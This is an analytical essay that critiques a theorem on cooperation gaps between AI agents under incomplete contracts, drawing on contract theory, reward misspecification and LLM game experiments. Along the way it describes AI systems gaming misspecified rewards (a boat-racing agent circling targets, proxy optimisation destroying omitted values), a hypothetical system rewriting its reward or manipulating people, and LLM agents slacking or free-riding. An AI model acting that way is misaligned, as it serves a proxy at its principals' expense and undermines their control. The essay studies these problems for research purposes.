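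The loss of 1 depends heavily on η. If η were not subtracted from the hard worker's payoff, one agent slacking would give welfare of 8 + 12 = 20, the same as both working hard, and the gap would disappear. Huang and colleagues added η to make mutual hard work the only first-best profile. They note that any value between 0 and ε would do, and chose the midpoint for convenience. If η were 3 instead of 1, an agent working hard with a slacking partner would get 5, less than the 6 from slacking too. Both would then slack, and the gap would rise to 8. The theorem proves that self-interested agents lose some welfare in this game, but it doesn't determine how much. Depending on the payoffs, the loss could be a twentieth of the welfare or two fifths of it.

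The same formulas produce a second family of games from the stag hunt, a dilemma in which an agent wants to contribute if its partner does but not otherwise. With R = 12, T = 8, P = 0 and S = −1, the effort cost is again 2 and η is again 1. Without a contract, there is an equilibrium in which one agent works hard while the other contributes carelessly, with welfare of 19. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, with welfare of −4. The cooperation gap depends only on the best equilibrium, so it is 1 without a contract, and no contract that ignores effort can reduce it. A contract that moved the agents from mutual defection to the better equilibrium would raise welfare by 23, but the cooperation gap would not reflect that gain.

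## How much does the theorem prove?

In the hidden-effort game, the best contract falls one point short of the first best. Theorem 6 shows that some shortfall is unavoidable if every available mechanism has Property 5. But this is a strong condition, because it already means that in some states no first-best profile is an equilibrium. It takes only one more step to conclude that the best equilibrium in those states isn't first best.

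The converse of this step also holds, which Huang and colleagues don't mention. If a mechanism has a positive cooperation gap, then in at least one state its best equilibrium has less than first-best welfare. No first-best profile can be an equilibrium in that state, because it would then be the best equilibrium. Every state in the model has positive probability, so the mechanism has Property 5. A mechanism therefore has Property 5 exactly when its gap is positive, and the theorem's conclusion restates its assumption.

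The proof is still correct, but it doesn't show whether a particular contract must waste value, because that depends on whether Property 5 holds. Huang and colleagues derive this assumption from limits on evidence and on penalties. They also argue that settings in which a contract can cover everything are generally accepted to be unrealistic. This second argument doesn't justify the assumption, because a contract that can't cover everything may still cover enough.

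### A fine that works in both states

Huang and colleagues motivate Property 5 with the incontractible cell, a group of pooled states that share no first-best profile. They state in their appendix that the theorem applies whenever such a cell "carries a social dilemma". A small game that is not from their paper shows that this claim is too strong.

Two agents look after a shared online service. In some weeks traffic is heavy and both should work on speed. In other weeks the service is under attack and both should work on security. The agents can see which kind of week it is, but the contract's terms can't depend on it. Each agent can do the right task, do the wrong task or defect by doing nothing. The table lists agent A's payoff first.

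| | B does the right task | B does the wrong task | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A does the right task | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 | −1, 4 |
| A does the wrong task | 2.5, 2.5 | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| A defects | 4, −1 | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a strict social dilemma. An agent always does better for itself by defecting, but welfare always rises if it does either task instead. The two kinds of week form an incontractible cell, because welfare is highest when both agents work on speed in one and on security in the other.

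Suppose defecting now carries a fine of 2, the same in every week. A defector then gets 2 if the other agent cooperates and −2 if it doesn't. Doing the right task earns 3, 2.5 or −1 in the three columns, which is more than defecting earns in every column. When neither agent defects, the right task also earns 0.5 more than the wrong one. The only equilibrium is for both agents to do the right task, so the cooperation gap is zero.

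The enforcer only has to recognise defection and never learns what kind of week it is. The agents choose their own tasks, and once defecting doesn't benefit them, they prefer what is best for both. Huang and colleagues write that a designer facing an incontractible cell is "forced into a compromise", which would be true if the designer had to choose the agents' tasks.

The library example turned out differently because firm A preferred to write features whether or not the library was broken, while the first best required it to switch tasks depending on the library's state. Pooling states does harm when it prevents the contract from addressing a conflict of interest.

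### The same game or the same payments?

The paper's main text requires a mechanism to produce the same game in every state of a cell. One possible defence is that the fine breaks this rule, because the payoffs from working on speed still depend on the week. But those payoffs depend on the week without the fine too, so the rule would exclude even having no contract.

The appendix uses a weaker rule, under which only the payments must be the same throughout a cell. If an agent's payment and its payoff including that payment are both the same in two states, its original payoff must be the same too. If this holds for every agent and every profile, the same profiles are first best in both states and the cell isn't incontractible. The only way to satisfy both rules in an incontractible cell is therefore to ban actions until none of the remaining payoffs varies between states.

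The stricter rule wouldn't guarantee a loss even on its own. Suppose an outside owner takes over all the service's revenues and costs. The owner pays each agent 3 if both do the same task and nothing otherwise, so the agents play the same game every week. It has an equilibrium where both work on speed and another where both work on security. The cooperation gap is calculated from the best equilibrium in each state, so it is zero again. Agents that can see what kind of week it is could plausibly use that information to coordinate on the best equilibrium.

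The appendix's rule is the more sensible one, and both of the paper's lemmas rely on it.

### Contracts that ask the agents

A contract may also be able to base payments on what the agents report about the state. Huang and colleagues list "signaling devices" among the permitted mechanisms, but they define an equilibrium as a choice of the original actions only. That definition excludes reports that affect payments, and so rules out the kind of message game that Maskin and Tirole proposed.

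This exclusion matters in the library example, where the best payment for replacing the library still left a gap of 0.8. If the contract instead lets firm B order a replacement at a price of 8, B does so only when the library is broken, because it then gets 15 − 8 = 7 instead of 0. Firm A carries out the order, since 5 + 8 = 13 is more than the 12 it gets from writing features. The outcome is first best in both states, although the contract never mentions whether the library works.

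B would order a replacement for a broken library even if the firms could renegotiate. Without the order, they could still agree on a replacement and split the gain of 8, but B would then get only 4, less than it gets by ordering.

The theorem also assumes that agents can't bargain between learning the state and acting. If the firms can make a new deal after the library breaks, they will replace the library even without a contract, as Coase would expect. The loss in Grossman and Hart's theory remains even after such bargaining because it comes from investments that the firms have already made. Bargaining can remove the loss in Huang and colleagues' theorem, so that loss is most relevant to agents that must act quickly or can't make side payments.

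Huang and colleagues discuss Maskin and Tirole, and reply that Segal, as well as Hart and Moore, contested the assumption that parties can rule out renegotiation. They also let the agents in one of their simulations revise the contract every month. The reply is persuasive when the right product is one of a great many, but much weaker for the library, which has only two states and a contract that renegotiation doesn't undermine.

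Hidden effort is a harder test, because by the time the agents can report on it, they have already done the work. Suppose each agent in the hidden-effort game can see how hard the other worked. With contributing enforced, add these terms:

- Each agent reports whether either of them slacked.
- If both name the same slacker, it pays the other agent 3.
- If the reports disagree, each agent pays 20 to an outsider.

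An agent that expects an honest report from its partner does best to report honestly too, because it loses 20 if their reports disagree. When both report honestly, slacking earns 12 − 3 = 9 instead of 10, so both work hard. The gap, as Huang and colleagues measure it, is zero.

This contract is fragile, though. It is also an equilibrium for both agents to report that nobody slacked, whatever happened, and in that equilibrium an agent gains by slacking. If the agents can renegotiate, they will refuse to give 40 to an outsider, so disagreement is no longer punished. For this reason, Bull and Watson assume that payments must balance, so in their model reports alone can't separate two situations with the same evidence.

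Bond (2006), in *Are cheap talk and hard evidence both needed in the courtroom?*, worked out when messages help. Suppose A should pay B a fine of 8 if A fails to deliver a module, and the module is the only proof of delivery. B could then gain by hiding a delivered module and claiming the fine. The contract can prevent this by letting A admit failure and by punishing both firms if B shows no module and A admits nothing. In Bond's example, the punishment is a gamble that at least one firm dislikes enough for the punishment to work, but the contract could instead make each firm pay 10 to an outsider.

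If A hasn't delivered, it will admit this, because it then loses 8 instead of 10. If A has delivered, it won't claim to have failed, so B must show the module to avoid losing 10. The contract also makes A pay 9 if it says it failed and B shows the module, so that B never gains by hiding it. Bond finds that combining such messages and punishments expands what a contract can achieve, but that under certain conditions neither does so alone. If the firms can renegotiate the punishment, messages add nothing.

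Even with messages, no contract can guarantee different outcomes in every equilibrium for two situations in which the evidence and the parties' preferences are the same. *Direct implementation with evidence* (2024) proves a related result. When agents report the state and present evidence, a contract can guarantee outcomes regardless of their preferences if and only if those outcomes depend only on differences in the evidence.

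These results support the lemma about unverifiable defection better than Huang and colleagues claim. If a contract has to work reliably, or the agents can renegotiate, reports can't replace missing evidence of past effort. But the paper's measure counts only the best equilibrium, and by that measure the theorem holds only if reports are excluded by assumption.

Huang and colleagues' ICML abstract changes "no realistic mechanism" to "no common mechanism", which narrows the claim from every contract people could feasibly write to the contracts they generally use. The claim is still too broad without Property 5, because a buyer's right to order a service at a fixed price is a very common kind of contract and closes the gap in the library example.

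### Hidden effort is not an unforeseen event

Huang and colleagues introduce the theorem by arguing that nobody can account for every future state. Yet everyone in their model knows all the possible states and how likely each one is, and the agents also know which one has occurred. An event that nobody had thought of would be missing from the list of states. The model can represent such an event only from the viewpoint of an outsider who adds it to the list and notes that the contract's wording doesn't cover it.

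They also argue that some events are irreducibly random, so even a very expressive contract couldn't predict them. But a contract can provide for an event without predicting it. A farmer's insurance can pay out after hail even though neither side knew when hail would fall. The parties only have to describe hail in advance and be able to prove that it fell.

The two lemmas that support Property 5, on missing evidence and limited penalties, don't depend on unforeseen events. Both can apply even when there is only one possible state and everybody understands it perfectly. Tirole counts such problems as part of standard contract theory, his benchmark for judging incomplete contracts. Huang and colleagues have good arguments that hidden effort and limited liability can waste value, but they have proved much less about surprises such as the broken library.

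Even hidden effort doesn't always cause a loss. In *Efficient and nearly efficient partnerships*, Legros and Matthews (1993) revisited Holmström's problem of a team that shares an output everyone can see. They found that many such teams can reach the first best without an outsider, including almost all teams whose members each choose from a finite list of actions.

A simple case suggests why. Suppose agents A and B write a program worth 20 if both work hard, 17 if only A slacks, and 15 if only B slacks. Anyone who sees the value can tell who slacked, so the contract can make that agent compensate the other. This would fail if slacking by either agent reduced the value by the same amount, or if luck also affected the value.

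Agents in Huang and colleagues' model also choose from finite lists, so the loss in their hidden-effort game depends on the enforcer seeing very little. When one agent slacks, the payoffs change from 10 and 10 to 12 and 7, so an enforcer that could inspect either firm's accounts would know what had happened. The lemma about evidence therefore requires both the effort and its results to be unverifiable.

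Legros and Matthews also show that a large class of other teams can get close to the first best if one member occasionally chooses an inefficient action at random. How close they can get depends only on how much liability the members can bear. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss can't fall below some positive amount, but their proof considers only equilibria in which nobody randomises, so it doesn't apply to these arrangements.

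Huang and colleagues call their result "correctly limited" because it excludes contracts that cover everything or allow unlimited payments. But a contract can secure full cooperation without doing either. The agents running the online service needed only a fine of 2 for an action the enforcer could already see.

### How large is the loss?

Even where Property 5 holds, the loss may be too small to matter. If the library broke once in a million projects instead of once in ten, the theorem would still hold, but the expected loss without a payment would fall from 0.8 to 0.000008.

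In the hidden-effort game, welfare is −4 without a contract, 19 with a contract that enforces contributing, and 20 in the first best. The contract recovers 23 of the 24 points lost without it. The proportion recovered is the same for every prisoner's dilemma in Huang and colleagues' family of games, because the loss is always 2(R − P) without a contract and η = (R − P)/12 with one.

With any other η their construction allows, the contract would still recover more than 22 of the 24 points. They are right that there is a limit to what external incentives can achieve in this game, but the game also shows that contracts can work well.

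The gap also depends on the units. If the payoffs are in thousands of dollars, converting them to dollars turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 1,000. The price of stability avoids this by dividing first-best welfare by welfare in the best equilibrium. For the hidden-effort game under the contract, it is 20/19, or about 1.05, in either unit.

But the ratio depends on where zero is set on the payoff scale. Without a contract it would be 20/(−4) = −5, which has no useful meaning. Adding 10 to every payoff would change it to 40/16 = 2.5 without changing any choice in the game, while the gap would stay at 24. The gap is therefore more useful for comparing two contracts in the same game, but a ratio can help compare projects of different sizes if welfare is positive and has a natural zero.

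Huang and colleagues point out that the price of stability takes the game as given, while their designer can rewrite it. That distinction fits the smallest gap that any available mechanism can achieve. The gap for one mechanism is closer to the price of stability than they suggest, since it compares the same two quantities by subtraction and then averages over the states. The new element is their claim about all the available mechanisms at once.

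Both measures assume that the agents reach the best equilibrium. The smallest gap also assumes that somebody chooses the contract with the highest welfare, but in practice one of the parties often writes the contract.

An example based on Tirole's model of research shows how much welfare can be lost this way. A laboratory with no money of its own tries to produce an invention worth 20 to a buyer. It succeeds with probability *e* if it bears a cost of 20*e*². A reward of 20 for success would lead it to choose *e* = 1/2, the first-best level, which gives welfare of 5. But that reward would leave the buyer with nothing, so the buyer offers 10, which maximises its own profit. The laboratory then chooses *e* = 1/4, and welfare falls to 3.75. The parties lose a quarter of the available welfare even though the smallest possible gap is zero, because a court can verify the invention and the reward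 covers everything it needs to.

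## What if the agents' goals are themselves underspecified?

In Tirole's example, an invention is worth 20 to the buyer in money. An AI agent's payoffs are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues define welfare as the sum of the agents' payoffs and regard cooperation among agents as a harder question than whether each agent is aligned with its user. But a trained agent pursues a reward that its designers wrote down or estimated, which may match only roughly what its owner, whom economists call the principal, wants. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) uses separate symbols for the agent's objective and the principal's welfare and treats the difference as a cost of delegation. When the two differ, a contract can achieve the best outcome by the agents' own measure and leave both principals worse off.

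### A reward function as a contract

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward function to a contract between the designer and the machine. A reward function assigns a number to every combination of state and action, so a perfect one would work like a complete contract, but real ones have gaps. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finish the race.

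Gaps in agents' goals have much the same causes as gaps in contracts. Designers can't think of every situation, and covering the ones they do think of takes a lot of engineering work. They also leave out qualities that nobody yet knows how to make a machine learn, just as contracts leave out facts that no court can verify. Designers may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later, much as firms plan to renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

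The parallel does not extend to the source of the conflict of interest. A human worker has interests before any contract exists, and the contract must give them an incentive to serve the employer. An AI system gets its goal from its designer without bargaining over it, and a conflict arises only once the system is running on a reward function that differs from what the designer meant. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system weakly strategic if it then scores well on its stated reward at the human's expense. A strongly strategic system would also rewrite its reward function, alter its hardware or manipulate people. Renegotiation becomes a problem again with such a system, because designers who found a better reward function might have to "buy out" the old one.

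People also use law and social norms to fill gaps in a contract. Someone hired to carry boxes will walk around a vase even if the contract doesn't mention it, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

Economists sometimes suggest selling the firm to the agent as a remedy for an incomplete contract, because the agent then bears all the consequences of its own choices. The equivalent for an AI system would be to give it the full human utility function, which its designers couldn't write. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest a partial version. A social network could reward its photo-tagging system for the network's size and revenue as well as for correct tags, and penalise it for bad publicity. Those measures reflect values that nobody thought to include in the tagging task.

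Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, apply the comparison to language models, whose developers often estimate the reward function instead of writing it. Human raters compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model r so that the probability of preferring answer 1 to answer 0 is

e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₀).

If answer 1 scores one point higher, for example, the reward model predicts that raters will prefer it 73% of the time. The reward model reflects only the kinds of answers that raters saw and the differences they noticed. If it gives long answers higher scores, training will teach the language model to pad its answers. Stanczak and colleagues also describe the language model as accepting or rejecting the contract. That seems strained, since training changes a model's behaviour without asking for its consent.

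*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) calls the 2018 account mostly a conceptual framework. That account shows why reward functions have gaps, but not how much harm those gaps do.

### What happens to whatever the designer leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an underspecified goal. In the model, a person values L attributes of the world, and their utility U rises with each one. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states s are possible, and C also rises with every attribute, so the world can't have more of everything. The person gives a robot a proxy, a simplified utility function that depends on only J of the L attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

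Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, so U is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designer puts only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

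Suppose the four attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. As the system raises the first two, it must lower the others.

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True utility rises at first, so the designer would conclude from early results that the proxy was good. True utility then falls below its starting level while the proxy keeps improving.

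The zeros in the last row illustrate the first theorem: if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. The lowest value may still be tolerable.

The main theorem says when it is a disaster. Suppose a software agent divides a fixed amount of work between features x and security y, both measured from today's level, so that x + y can't exceed 0. Let the true value be

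U = −2^(−x) − 2^(−y).

U is currently −2. If the agent is rewarded only for features and moves five units of work from security to features, U falls to about −32, and after ten units it falls to about −1,024. Extra features can add at most 1 to U in total, while each unit moved out of security does twice as much damage as the one before.

If the true value were 2x + y, every unit moved to features would gain 2 and lose 1, so optimising the same proxy would keep raising the true value indefinitely. The two cases differ in a condition called compactness, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than any given level of utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if compactness holds and at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough, fully optimising any incomplete proxy brings utility below any given level. If compactness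 fails, some incomplete proxy avoids this outcome.

A sufficient condition for compactness uses what they call sensitivity, the utility an attribute adds per unit of the constraint it uses up:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ).

Suppose that U and C are sums of separate terms for each attribute, and that raising an attribute always uses up at least some minimum amount of the constraint. Then compactness holds if every attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. The features-and-security example meets all these conditions.

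The theorem describes behavior in the limit, which restricts what it implies for actual systems. An agent that stops optimizing partway may do only good, and many attributes can fall only so far, since an agent can delete a file only once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that their recommender meets the theorem's conditions, but squaring the attributes penalizes negative values too. The total therefore never falls below 14.1 under this proxy, so the loss is limited.

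### Remedies, and what they require

One remedy is to stop the robot from changing any omitted attribute, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is safe but can prevent any improvement. For example, with diversity and well-being fixed at 7, the recommender has no attention left to reallocate.

Another option is to let the person revise the proxy or switch the robot off at regular intervals. In the worst case, even this fails because the robot might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone could react. The person would then do best to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only as far as it must to raise the proxy.

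With an efficient robot, the person should put the most sensitive attributes in the proxy. In the recommender, an attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). Revenue and engagement quality start with sensitivities of 0.5 and the other two attributes with 0.07, so the designer's original proxy was right at first. Once all four values reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the designer should switch the system off. The result guarantees improvement up to that point only if the robot changes the world slowly relative to how often the person checks.

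If U is concave and C convex, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. At each step, the proxy contains only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot must leave the rest alone. For example, the recommender could first trade diversity for revenue until both were 5, then trade well-being for engagement quality.

These methods suit a designer who leaves attributes out because the full list is too long to write down. They help much less with an attribute that nobody can measure, such as well-being, because the designer still has to know how much it matters at the moment and sometimes has to reward it. In the language of contracts, they deal better with clauses that are too numerous to write than with clauses whose fulfillment can't be proved.

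A specified goal can also go wrong by rewarding something it shouldn't. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching a goal earns a large reward M, but the agent must first pass through a state with a true reward of −1. The proxy mistakenly gives this intermediate state a small positive reward, M/20. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a very long time in a state that earns nothing, so it gets a higher average proxy reward by staying in the intermediate state forever. It therefore never pursues the goal, even though the proxy gives the goal the correct reward.

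### Paying for what can be measured

*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) points out that economists had studied a similar problem with human workers. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discussed proposals to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

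Suppose a firm can measure how many features a programmer delivers but not how well they test them. An hour on features is worth 6 to the firm and an hour of testing is worth 8. The programmer does some testing without being paid for it, but each extra hour on features displaces half an hour of testing. The extra hour is then worth only 6 − ½ × 8 = 2 to the firm, so the best bonus is 2 an hour instead of 6. In general, for an agent indifferent to risk, the best bonus is

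α = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂.

B₁ is the value to the principal of a little more measured work, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. The fraction depends on the agent's private costs and is the amount of unmeasured work that each unit of measured work displaces. If each hour of measured work displaced three quarters of an hour of unmeasured work, the best bonus would be zero, and if it displaced more, the best bonus would be negative. If the tasks help each other, so that writing features makes testing easier, the fraction is negative and the best bonus is above 6.

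Holmstrom and Milgrom explain why contracts for home remodelling seldom reward finishing on time. Suppose the job is worth nothing to the owner without attention to detail, which nobody can measure, and the builder is equally willing to spend an hour on detail or on speed. Any bonus for speed then draws all the builder's effort away from detail, so a fixed fee is best even if the builder doesn't mind risk. The argument assumes that people will do some work without a bonus. An AI agent would need to get a similar willingness from its training.

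The principal can also split the job between workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom find it best to give easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and hard-to-measure tasks to another, with weak incentives. This would be simple with AI agents, since a firm can run one agent for features and another for tests.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI systems trained on a score. An answer has N qualities, of which the score covers K. The agent divides a limited budget of effort among them. The principal gives quality i a weight wᵢ and the score gives it a weight rᵢ, while the agent acts as if the weight were

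- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the score covers the quality,
- (1 − λ)wᵢ if it doesn't.

Here λ measures how much the score, rather than the principal's own aims, drives the agent. Wang and Huang prove that whenever λ is between 0 and 1, the agent puts too little effort into the qualities that the score does not measure.

For example, suppose clarity and accuracy are equally important, and each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The score covers only clarity, with the correct weight of 1, and λ is ½. The agent's weights are then 1 for clarity and ½ for accuracy. With 100 units of effort, it spends 80 on clarity and 20 on accuracy, when 50 each would be best. True value falls from 14.1 to 13.4, or about 5%. So a badly lopsided allocation can reduce true value only slightly, at least when both qualities have strongly diminishing returns.

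The same example contradicts another of their claims, that the agent puts too little effort into a covered quality if the score gives it less weight than the principal does. If the score's weight for clarity is 0.8 instead of 1, the agent still spends 76 units on it, well above 50. The claim ignores the effort that the agent moves from accuracy to clarity.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows with the number of tools an agent can use, because tools interact in pairs. Ten tools make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so evaluators will cover a shrinking share unless their budget grows as fast as the number of pairs. The argument assumes that a fixed proportion of pairs raises new questions of quality. Even then, covering a small share may be enough if most of the uncovered pairs hardly matter. Maximising a single overall score would give the first-best outcome if the score equalled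 the principal's true value, so Wang and Huang are wrong to suggest that such a score can control only one quality. The harm comes from scores that miss some qualities or weigh them wrongly.

### A contract that succeeds and does harm

So far, we have considered each agent acting alone. A contract between two agents with imperfect goals can lead to worse outcomes, even if the contract has no gaps.

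Suppose two agents build software for two firms, and each can use a fast or a careful method. Their designers reward each agent for the features it finishes and the faults it finds in the other's work, and penalize it for faults the other agent finds. If both are fast, neither looks for faults and each scores 10. If both are careful, they finish fewer features and each scores 8. If only one is careful, it scores 11 and the fast agent scores 0. The table lists agent A's specified reward first.

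| | Agent B is fast | Agent B is careful |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A is fast | 10, 10 | 0, 11 |
| Agent A is careful | 11, 0 | 8, 8 |

Being careful is dominant, because it earns an agent 11 rather than 10 if the other is fast, and 8 rather than 0 if the other is careful. By the agents' rewards, this is a social dilemma with "fast" as the cooperative choice. But the faults also hurt the firms' customers, and the reward functions leave out that harm. Each firm's true value is 9 if both agents are careful and 4 if both are fast.

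Now suppose the agents sign a contract that fines an agent 9 for using the careful method, and the enforcer sees every action. A careful agent now gets 11 − 9 = 2 against a fast partner and 8 − 9 = −1 against a careful one, less than the 10 and 0 it would get by using the fast method. Both agents therefore switch to the fast method.

| | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Total specified reward | 16 | 20 |
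| Cooperation gap in specified reward | 4 | 0 |
| Total true value to the firms | 18 | 8 |

This contract is a complete success by the standard of Theorem 6. Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem would predict it, since both agents gain and neither has a reason to refuse. But the firms lose more than half of what they had. They would be better off if the enforcer couldn't tell fast work from careful work, because no contract could then reward haste. Effort that the enforcer can't see causes a loss in Huang and colleagues' own game, but here it would protect the firms.

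Agents that care about each other's rewards would still face the problem. Huang and colleagues propose prosocial agents, which maximise their own payoff plus λ times welfare (this λ is unrelated to Wang and Huang's). With a fast partner, such an agent gets 10 + 20λ by being fast and 11 + 11λ by being careful. If λ is above 1/9, both agents being fast is an equilibrium even without a contract, but both being careful remains an equilibrium.

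The same contract would have been excellent if the true values had been 9 for fast and 4 for careful, so the example doesn't show that contracts between imperfectly aligned agents usually do harm. The contract's effect depends on whether the specified rewards and the true values rank the two outcomes in the same order, which can't be inferred from the cooperation gap.

### Control and cooperation

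*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies this two-layered situation in general. In a delegation game, each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. Each outcome gives the agents one set of payoffs and the principals another. A control problem occurs when an agent doesn't act as its principal wants, and a cooperation problem occurs when the agents work together badly.

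They illustrate failures of cooperation and control with two self-driving cars that can take the motorway, worth 6 to a car, or a beachfront road, worth 2. If both choose the same route, congestion reduces that value by 3 on the motorway or 2 by the beach. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each. This is a failure of cooperation, because they would average 4 if they split up. If one of the passengers would have preferred the beach, there is also a failure of control.

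Agents can fail to cooperate even when their principals control them perfectly. Sourbut and colleagues prove that if every agent has exactly its principal's preferences and pursues them flawlessly, the only equilibrium can still waste almost all the available welfare. For example, in a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation might pay each side 100 and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gets 101 and its partner −1. Both agents defect, so each principal gets 100 less than under mutual cooperation, in a game where payoffs span only 102.

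Perfect cooperation doesn't make up for poor control either, as the fast-or-careful example shows. Sourbut and colleagues measure alignment and capability separately, both for each agent with its principal and for the agents as a group. They prove that any one of these four measures can take any value while the other three stay the same, so progress on one need not bring progress on another. Their main theorem limits the principals' loss, compared with their best possible outcome. In simplified form:

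principals' loss ≤ misalignment + r × (agents' own loss) + miscalibration.

The agents' own loss is the value they miss out on, by their own measure, through individual mistakes or poor cooperation. The factor r converts their units into the principals'. A contract can reduce this term, but it doesn't change the misalignment term. The formula gives only an upper limit, so a contract can lower the limit and still raise the actual loss.

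Miscalibration can cause a loss even when agents are perfectly aligned and fully cooperative. Suppose one plan is worth 3 to principal A and 10 to principal B, and another is worth 5 to A and 1 to B. The first plan has the higher total, 13 to 6. But if A's designer happened to make all the rewards for A's agent ten times larger, the agents' totals would be 30 + 10 = 40 and 50 + 1 = 51, and agents that maximised their joint reward would choose the second plan. Multiplying a reward function by ten doesn't change what an agent prefers, but it changes the sum that Huang and colleagues call welfare. The problem disappears if all payoffs are in money, as between firms, but the rewards used in training have no common unit.

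Sourbut and colleagues also simulated random games with about ten outcomes, varying one of four measures at a time and holding the others at 0.9 out of 1. The principals' average welfare rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordination is easy in such small games. Because these results are averages, better cooperation could still hurt the principals in individual games.

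Alignment was also much easier than capability to estimate from limited data. One can estimate alignment by comparing the agent's payoffs with the principal's over a sample of outcomes, including ones the agents would never choose, but judging capability requires knowing what better or worse agents would have achieved. In the fast-or-careful case, the two firms would have needed to compare only two outcomes before letting their agents sign.

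## Do experiments with language models show the predicted loss?

To test their theory, Huang and colleagues gave agents explicit goals by writing the payoffs into each agent's prompt. They ran one-shot games and a fishing simulation with five language models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B. More capable models have since come out.

### One-shot games

The one-shot games are prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts told as stories. They come from *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which turned a public catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 stories based on six kinds of game, including 490 prisoner's dilemmas and 317 stag hunts. Huang and colleagues used only these two kinds and adapted some of the stories to include hidden effort.

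In one story, two companies that rent out AI models each decide whether to enforce safeguards against fraud. Enforcing them corresponds to contributing. A company can enforce them with high effort, through close monitoring and human review, or with low effort, by ticking boxes, and outsiders can't tell which it chose. If both enforce with high effort, each gets 46 points. By the formulas for the hidden-effort game, if one slacks while the other works hard, the slacker gets 60 and the other gets 25. If both slack, each gets 18.

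In the first condition, the agents had no contract and chose their actions without communicating. In the second, they negotiated a prose contract for up to five turns, knowing that nobody would enforce it. In the third, they negotiated in the same way, but another model turned the contract into a program that could fine the agents, move payoffs between them or replace their actions. The agents knew that the program had no information about their effort. Both agents in each game ran on the same model.

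Some agents had instructions to maximise their own payoff, some had instructions to maximise the group's total, and the rest had neither. Each model played 30 scenarios of each game five times under every combination of contract and instruction, with and without hidden effort, for a total of 27,000 games.

The table shows the percentage of games with hidden effort in which the agents reached the best outcome, averaged over the five models.

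| | Selfish | No instruction | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, no contract | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, unenforced prose | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, enforced code | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |
| Stag hunt, no contract | 15.1 | 28.1 | 100.0 |
| Stag hunt, unenforced prose | 16.7 | 94.4 | 99.5 |
| Stag hunt, enforced code | 32.1 | 82.4 | 97.7 |

Under enforced code, selfish agents reached the best outcome in 38.9% of prisoner's dilemmas and 32.1% of stag hunts, while prosocial agents reached it in 99.9% and 97.7%. Huang and colleagues put the gaps at 60 and 68 percentage points, far more than chance would produce. The averages are more reliable than the figures for individual models, which often have a margin of error of about 20 points.

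Without hidden effort, a contract can cover everything that matters, and the gap fell to 16 points in both games. The theory predicts a decrease. The remaining gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.36), but the true gap may not be zero. If it is 16 points, something other than hidden effort also contributes to it. Poor drafting is a likely cause, since GPT-4o wrote less effective contracts than the other models whether or not effort was hidden.

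Hidden effort doesn't explain the whole gap in the prisoner's dilemmas either. Under enforced code, the selfish agents contributed, with either high or low effort, 82% of the time in the prisoner's dilemmas and 98% of the time in the stag hunts. So about 18 percentage points of the 60-point gap in the prisoner's dilemmas came from free-riding, which the contract could have prevented, and the other 42 came from slacking. In the stag hunts, slacking accounted for 66 of the 68 points.

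### A score that counts only perfect outcomes

These percentages, which Huang and colleagues call "utilitarian efficiency", are the fraction of games in which the agents reached the outcome with the highest welfare. Any other outcome counts as zero, so the score is not a share of the available welfare, as its name might suggest.

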